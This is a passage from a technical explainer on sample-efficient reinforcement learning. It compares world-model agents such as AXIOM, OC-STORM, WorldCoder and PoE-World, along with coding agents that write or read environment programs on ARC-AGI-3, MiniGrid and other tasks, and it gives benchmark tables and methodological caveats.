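2. The second groups objects of similar colour and shape into types, so that what the agent learns about one coin applies to the others.
3. The third is a collection of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, that all the objects share.
4. The fourth predicts the reward and which motion each object will follow next. It uses the object's type, position and speed, the agent's action, and the nearest other object.

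Each motion is a linear function of the object's current state. For a ball with height x and vertical velocity v, free flight is x′ = x + v and v′ = v, while a bounce changes the second equation to v′ = −v. To predict the ball, the model needs two motions and a rule for when to switch between them.

AXIOM starts with a small model and adds a component when nothing in the model explains a new observation well enough, so it can learn from a single event. Every 500 frames, it tries merging similar components in the model's fourth part and keeps a merger if the model's predictions don't get worse. For example, when a ball drops off the screen in several places, AXIOM first forms several separate rules. After merging them, it can predict a penalty anywhere along the bottom edge.

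Before each action, AXIOM simulates 512 action sequences of 32 steps, three times each, or about 49,000 steps in total. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward plus a small bonus for the information it is expected to provide about how the objects interact.

The researchers compared AXIOM with BBF and DreamerV3 on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten simple games they had created. The table shows the total reward over the first 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs:

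| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |

AXIOM was far ahead of both rivals on Hunt, Gold, Fruits and Explode. On Impact and Bounce, its lead over DreamerV3 was small compared with the variation between runs. AXIOM was behind both rivals on Cross and Drive in the figures Heins and colleagues report, although they write that it at least matched both in every game.

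Longer runs on two of the games, Hunt and Gold, give a rough idea of how many steps AXIOM saves. On Hunt, BBF needed 100,000 steps to reach the score AXIOM had after 10,000, while DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. On Gold, BBF and DreamerV3 both levelled off below AXIOM. Some of AXIOM's lead may come from the settings used for the other algorithms. BBF ran mostly with settings designed for 100,000 steps, and Rainbow's results on Atari improved greatly after it was retuned for a small number of steps.

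Removing merging from AXIOM cut its score from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt. In both games the player can move freely around the screen and has to apply what it learned in one place to others. Removing the bonus for learning raised AXIOM's average score in eight of the ten games. On Cross, where the player has to cross a busy road, this version had the best score of all, −7, because it stopped trying to cross after a few collisions. Total reward is therefore a poor measure of skill in a game where the agent can avoid penalties by giving up.

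None of the tests removed AXIOM's division into objects, so they don't show how much of its lead comes from that built-in knowledge and how much from its planning or learning method.

### Games made to fit the agent

The games in Gameworld 10k closely match AXIOM's assumptions. They consist of single-coloured shapes that move smoothly and interact only occasionally. Heins and colleagues say they avoided benchmarks such as Atari because complex images, complex physics and long delays before rewards can obscure how fast an agent learns. Avoiding them is reasonable for studying one ability at a time, but it removes many of the situations in which AXIOM's assumptions would fail.

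Some of AXIOM's advantage would probably disappear on Atari. AXIOM might split a character drawn in several colours into several blobs, and a blob with one width and one height can't represent the shape of a maze wall. AXIOM also doesn't estimate value beyond the 32 steps it imagines, so a reward further away can't affect its plan. DreamerV3 imagines only 15 steps, but its critic estimates the rewards that come after them.

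The researchers acknowledge that they engineered AXIOM's knowledge by hand, and they hope a later version will learn such assumptions from data, which could make the method usable on Atari and Minecraft. The choice of assumptions affects how well AXIOM plays. In one test, the researchers set how close two objects must be to interact, instead of letting AXIOM learn the distance, and its score rose from −49 to −22 on Drive and from 180 to 234 on Explode. But they had to tune this distance for the game.

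### Objects from a pretrained network

An agent can also get its knowledge of objects from a network trained on ordinary video. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) adds such a network to STORM, one of the world-model agents tested on Atari, to make a new agent called OC-STORM. A person first marks the important objects in about 6 to 12 frames of a game. A segmentation network called Cutie then finds those objects in every new frame and represents each one as a list of numbers. The world model predicts how these lists and a small version of the whole image change, and the policy learns from imagined rollouts, as in DreamerV3.

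This should keep the model from omitting small objects, as happened with the ball in Pong. In Hollow Knight, a modern action game with detailed scenery, STORM's model reproduced the background but left out the enemy the player was fighting.

On 26 Atari games, OC-STORM's mean human-normalized score was 134.8%, compared with 114.2% for STORM in the same tests. The median hardly changed, from 42.5% to 43.8%. Krull, a game with very high normalized scores, accounts for more than half of the increase in the mean. Still, the score rose in 18 games and fell in seven. The same addition also raised DreamerV3's mean from 106.6% to 119.4%. OC-STORM scores well below EfficientZero and BBF. Its 100,000 steps also don't include the video used to train Cutie.

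The gains depended on whether the network could find the objects. In the 13 games where it could reliably identify everything that mattered, the mean rose from 147.7% to 186.2%. In the other 13, it rose only from 80.8% to 83.4%.

For Hollow Knight, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues trained agents to fight six different bosses, with 100,000 steps (about three hours of play) for each. OC-STORM had a higher average return against all six, and in most fights it learned faster than STORM:

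| Boss | Fights won, STORM | Fights won, OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Mage Lord | 5% | 48% |
| Hornet Protector | 67% | 100% |
| Mantis Lords | 72% | 83% |
| Mawlek | 98% | 98% |
| Pure Vessel | 0% | 0% |
| God Tamer | 70% | 55% |

The return counts damage to the enemy, not victories, so OC-STORM could do more damage to God Tamer and still win less often. The results for each boss come from only three training runs, each tested in 20 fights. With four times as much training, OC-STORM beat Pure Vessel in 13% of fights, and STORM beat it in 7%.

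Segmentation networks like Cutie can confuse identical objects, because they were built mainly to track one object at a time. They are also poorly suited to describing walls and open spaces, so OC-STORM still needs the whole image. Detection was unreliable in five of the seven Atari games where OC-STORM's score fell. The largest drop was in Hero, from 11,434 to 6,441. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, both OC-STORM and STORM scored zero, so knowing where the cars were didn't help OC-STORM earn a first reward.

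## Coding agents that read or write the world model as a program

EMPA learned games quickly partly because its designers had written a special language for describing them. A large language model doesn't need such a language. It has learned from its training text that keys tend to open doors and that walls block movement, and it can write the rules of a new game in an ordinary programming language such as Python. A coding agent is a language model that can also run its programs and revise them based on the results.

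A language model can act as a world model by predicting the next state in words. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with having the language model write a program that makes the predictions. The program gives the same answer every time, and the agent can check it against everything it has seen. Planning with the program also requires no further calls to the language model.

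### A program that has to explain every step

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, had GPT-4 write two Python functions, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the reward. A state is a list of objects with their positions and properties, such as whether a door is locked. After at least ten actions, the agent repeats these steps:

1. It checks whether the program reproduces every recorded transition and reward exactly.
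2. It checks whether, according to the program, some sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal.
3. If either check fails, it shows GPT-4 the program and what is wrong with it, and asks for a corrected version.
4. It plans with the program and takes the next action, or a random one 5% of the time.

The second check gives the agent a reason to explore before its first reward. Suppose its task is to open a door with a key it has never touched. The check requires the program to describe a world in which the agent can succeed, so the program might predict a reward for touching the key. The agent then touches the key, which gives it the key but no reward, and corrects the program.

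Tang and colleagues prove a limit on how long this can take. Let D be the length of the shortest route between the two states that are furthest apart. Let K be the size of the largest set of observations in which none follows from the others, given the programs the agent might write. If the true rules are among those programs and the agent plans perfectly, it reaches the goal within

D × (K + 1)

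actions. Each plan that fails produces an observation that the earlier ones didn't imply, which can happen at most K times and costs at most D actions each time. With D = 20 and K = 10, the limit is 220 actions. For a plain table of outcomes, K is the number of state-action pairs, because no entry implies anything about another. In Dyna-Q's small maze that would be about 185. A program needs less experience because one rule covers many states.

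In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, WorldCoder wrote a working model of the game from its first 50 actions. Deep reinforcement learning, with or without a world model, took over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Writing the model cost about $15 in GPT-4 usage. The agent couldn't solve levels with five or more boxes because the search became too hard.

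Sokoban dates from 1982, so GPT-4 had almost certainly read about it. That knowledge wasn't enough to play well, since an agent that asked a language model for each move solved only 15% of basic levels. Tang and colleagues added teleporters to the game that stop working when a box blocks them, and WorldCoder learned this rule too. The method requires a world without randomness where the agent can see everything that matters.

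### Hundreds of small programs

One long program becomes hard to correct as a game gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used a language model to write hundreds of small programs instead. Each one covers a single regularity, such as "touching a skull kills the player". The world model multiplies their predictions for the next observation o′:

p(o′) ∝ p₁(o′)^θ₁ × p₂(o′)^θ₂ × …

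The weight θ of each program determines its influence on the combined prediction. Suppose the player's horizontal speed can be −2, 0 or 2. One program applies when the player presses left, and gives these speeds probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Another applies when there is a wall, and gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If both apply, and the first has weight 1 and the second weight 2, the combined probability of a speed of 0 is 88%. A program that doesn't apply to a situation gives every outcome the same probability, so it doesn't affect the result.

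PoE-World adjusts its programs' weights to make the observed transitions as likely as possible, then deletes the programs with low weights, so a bad rule has little effect on the predictions. For the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, WorldCoder produced a single program of fewer than 100 lines that wrongly allowed the player to fly. PoE-World's model had more than 4,000 lines and captured how platforms and ladders restrict movement.

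Both agents started with a demonstration of under 1,000 frames for each game, then took at most 3,000 steps of their own:

| Agent | Real steps | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100,000 | −21 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | Demonstration + up to 3,000 | −17 | 0 |
| PoE-World | Demonstration + up to 3,000 | −12 | 100 |
| PPO | 20,000,000 | 17 | 0 |

PoE-World's 100 points in Montezuma's Revenge are for the first key, which PPO never reached. However, PoE-World's planner is given what earns a reward and doesn't have to learn it, while PPO had to find the key by chance. The planner also succeeded in only five of nine tries in another test, so 100 is probably its best score rather than its typical one.

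In Pong, PoE-World still loses by 12 points. PPO needed over a million steps to overtake it, but PPO is a weak baseline when data are scarce. DIAMOND, one of the world-model agents tested on Atari, wins by about 20 points after 100,000 steps. PoE-World also depends on an object detector that the researchers had to repair by hand for each game, so they tested only two.

Accuracy was again a poor guide to how useful a model is. PoE-World also learns constraints that rule out impossible scenes. Without them, it predicted the next observation in Montezuma's Revenge about as well as before (30% correct instead of 31%), but the planner succeeded only two times out of nine instead of five.

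### Games that hide their rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests whether an agent can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. The agent gets no instructions or stated goal. Each game has several levels, which share basic rules and add new ones.

The score measures sample efficiency directly. For each completed level, it is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the agent needed, squared (*Algebraic World Model*, 2026). If a person needs 20 actions and the agent 40, the agent gets 25%. According to *VISTA* (2026), the people were playing for the first time, a level can score at most 115%, and unfinished levels score zero.

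*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) tests an agent that writes a Python model of each game, checks it against past observations, simplifies it and plans with it. On the 25 public games, the agent scored 58% with GPT-5.5 and 41% with GPT-5.4. The agent was otherwise the same, so the stronger language model accounts for the difference.

*Tycho* (2026) compares agents that write a world model with agents that only reason about the next move. With the newest language models, every version, including the one that never writes a world model, averages at least 98.68% on the public games. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models take fewer actions when they write a world model. Anthropic's Claude models don't write one unless prompted, and they take fewer actions when the system automatically has a faulty world model repaired. On these games, agents no longer need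 a program for a near-perfect score, but it still saves some experience.

The programs can be short. The agent in *Algebraic World Model* ended up with a median of six object types and ten rules per game. Its final rules accepted every valid transition in new recordings of play. Before the agent simplified them, the rules had accepted only 67% to 70% of valid transitions on screens it hadn't seen. The agent's official action counts need careful interpretation, because in 22 games the scored run came after unscored sessions.

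The public games have been available for months, so results on hidden games are better evidence of learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on the hidden games in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000. In that standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. EconoTimes (2026) reports 99.9% for the same model with a different setup, called a Provider Adapter. Memory probably explains much of the gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model's score tripled when it could keep its previous reasoning and condense its long history.

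Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter by December. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with a much smaller system, which runs an open model on a single GPU. That agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. It learns each game without changing the network's weights.

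### Reading the rules instead of learning them

Coding agents can also read a world model that is already written as a program. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of various environments and had it write a policy as a program. The agent could test each version in the environment and revise it based on what went wrong, for up to 1,600 episodes per task. The finished program received only the observations available to the rival agents, and it ran without the language model.

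The table gives the average number of real steps needed to reach a target score in five of the 16 tasks. The baselines were DQN and DreamerV3 in MiniGrid (a set of small grid worlds), PPO and DreamerV3 in LunarLander and BipedalWalker, and two multi-agent methods in StarCraft.

| Task | Model-free agent | Agent with learned world model | Coding agent with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid DoorKey | Never | 400,000 | 1,789 |
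| MiniGrid FourRooms | Never | 3,100,000 | 3,651 |
| StarCraft, three units against five | 1,617,569 | 1,821,847 | 19,409 |
| LunarLander without wind | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| BipedalWalker | 633,333 | 2,166,667 | 529,773 |

In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The coding agent needed 1,789 steps, 224 times fewer than DreamerV3. This ratio understates the difference in practice, because the coding agent's count includes the 100 episodes of the test it had to pass, while the rivals' counts leave out their test episodes. Its steps average 18 per test episode, about what a direct route might take, so the first program probably worked almost unchanged. In a coordination task with 25-step episodes, the count was exactly 2,500, which is the length of one test, so the agent took no practice steps.

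In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot has to walk without falling, the saving over PPO was only 16%. The source code contains the laws of motion, but a reader can't easily tell from them which sequence of joint movements will keep the robot upright. So the agent had to watch the robot fall and adjust the rules. In one revision, it lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22, which made the robot switch legs sooner. DreamerV3 took four times as many steps to reach the target but finished with a higher score.

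Access to source code also solves the problem of finding the first reward, because the agent can read what earns it. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the intermediate rewards from four StarCraft tasks, the model-free agent won no games, while the coding agent still won every game in three of the tasks and 56% in the fourth. In six other tasks, which involve following written instructions in a grid world, the coding agent succeeded every time without any demonstrations or practice steps.

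### Recordings without practice

The agent did much less well when it had to learn precise movements from recordings and couldn't test its programs. The scores below are averages on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is an expert:

| Tasks | Coding agent | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through a maze | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| Steering a four-legged body through a maze | 71.7 | 63.0 |
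| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| Walking, running and hopping | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Using a pen, a hammer and a door with a robot hand | 17.4 | 34.8 |

On the last two groups, the agent scored lower than even a neural network that simply imitated the recorded actions. The agent could read the source code but not run it, and it couldn't train neural networks, so it had to fit simpler statistical models. For one walking robot, it chose a controller that predicted the recorded actions better in the most successful situations. The controller scored 3.7, and the robot ended up behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 episodes. Small differences from the recorded movements take a robot into positions that the recordings don't cover, and without practice the agent had no way to notice this.

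### The same agent without the source code

Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent without the source code, but still gave it a description of each task and let it test its programs. With the code, it scored higher on eight of the 16 tasks, lower on three and the same on five. Both versions succeeded in every MiniGrid test episode. In BipedalWalker, the average score was 296 with the code and 236 without it.

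Most of the success on these tasks therefore comes from what the language model already knows and what it learns from testing. The paper doesn't report how many steps the version without the code needed, so it's unclear how much of the 224-fold saving in DoorKey comes from reading the code. Reading the code did make the finished program more efficient in FourRooms. The agent had read that each inner wall has exactly one opening, so after seeing one it didn't look for others. It averaged 28 actions per episode instead of 34.

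The code made a larger difference when the agent had to learn from recordings and couldn't practise. On one set of kitchen recordings with few successful examples, the agent completed all four tasks in 92% of episodes with the code and 3% without it. The code specifies when each object counts as in its final position, so the agent could work out what each recorded movement had achieved.

### What the step counts leave out

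The coding agent received the rules in full and without errors, while DreamerV3 had to learn them from its own steps, so these results don't show that a coding agent learns a world model faster than DreamerV3. A fairer baseline would also have had the rules, for example by searching with the simulator.

The environments are public too, so the language model may have seen their code and solutions in training. The standard source files for LunarLander and BipedalWalker include simple hand-written controllers. The one for BipedalWalker uses a speed threshold of 0.29, the same number as in the agent's early program, so the agent may have started from that controller. The good results on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games make it unlikely that such agents only repeat what they have memorized, but those results don't show how much memorization helped here.

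The step counts also exclude the enormous amount of text and code used to train GPT-6 Astra. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running the model cost an average of $0.91 per MiniGrid task and $14 to $26 per task in the other three groups of environments.

The researchers argue that many systems people want to control are themselves software, or have a detailed simulation, and that an agent wastes information if it ignores the available code. The resulting policy is also a program that an engineer can read and correct. When the researchers changed the size of a MiniGrid task or the agent's field of view, revising the policy once, without any practice, usually restored a success rate of 100%. They suggest still using reinforcement learning to improve a policy that a coding agent has written.

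Saving steps with this method matters least when the source code is exact, because anyone who has a simulator's code can usually run it millions of times with little effort. Real steps are harder to collect on physical machines, but there the code is only an approximation. Zhang and colleagues leave the use of incomplete or uncertain models to future research.
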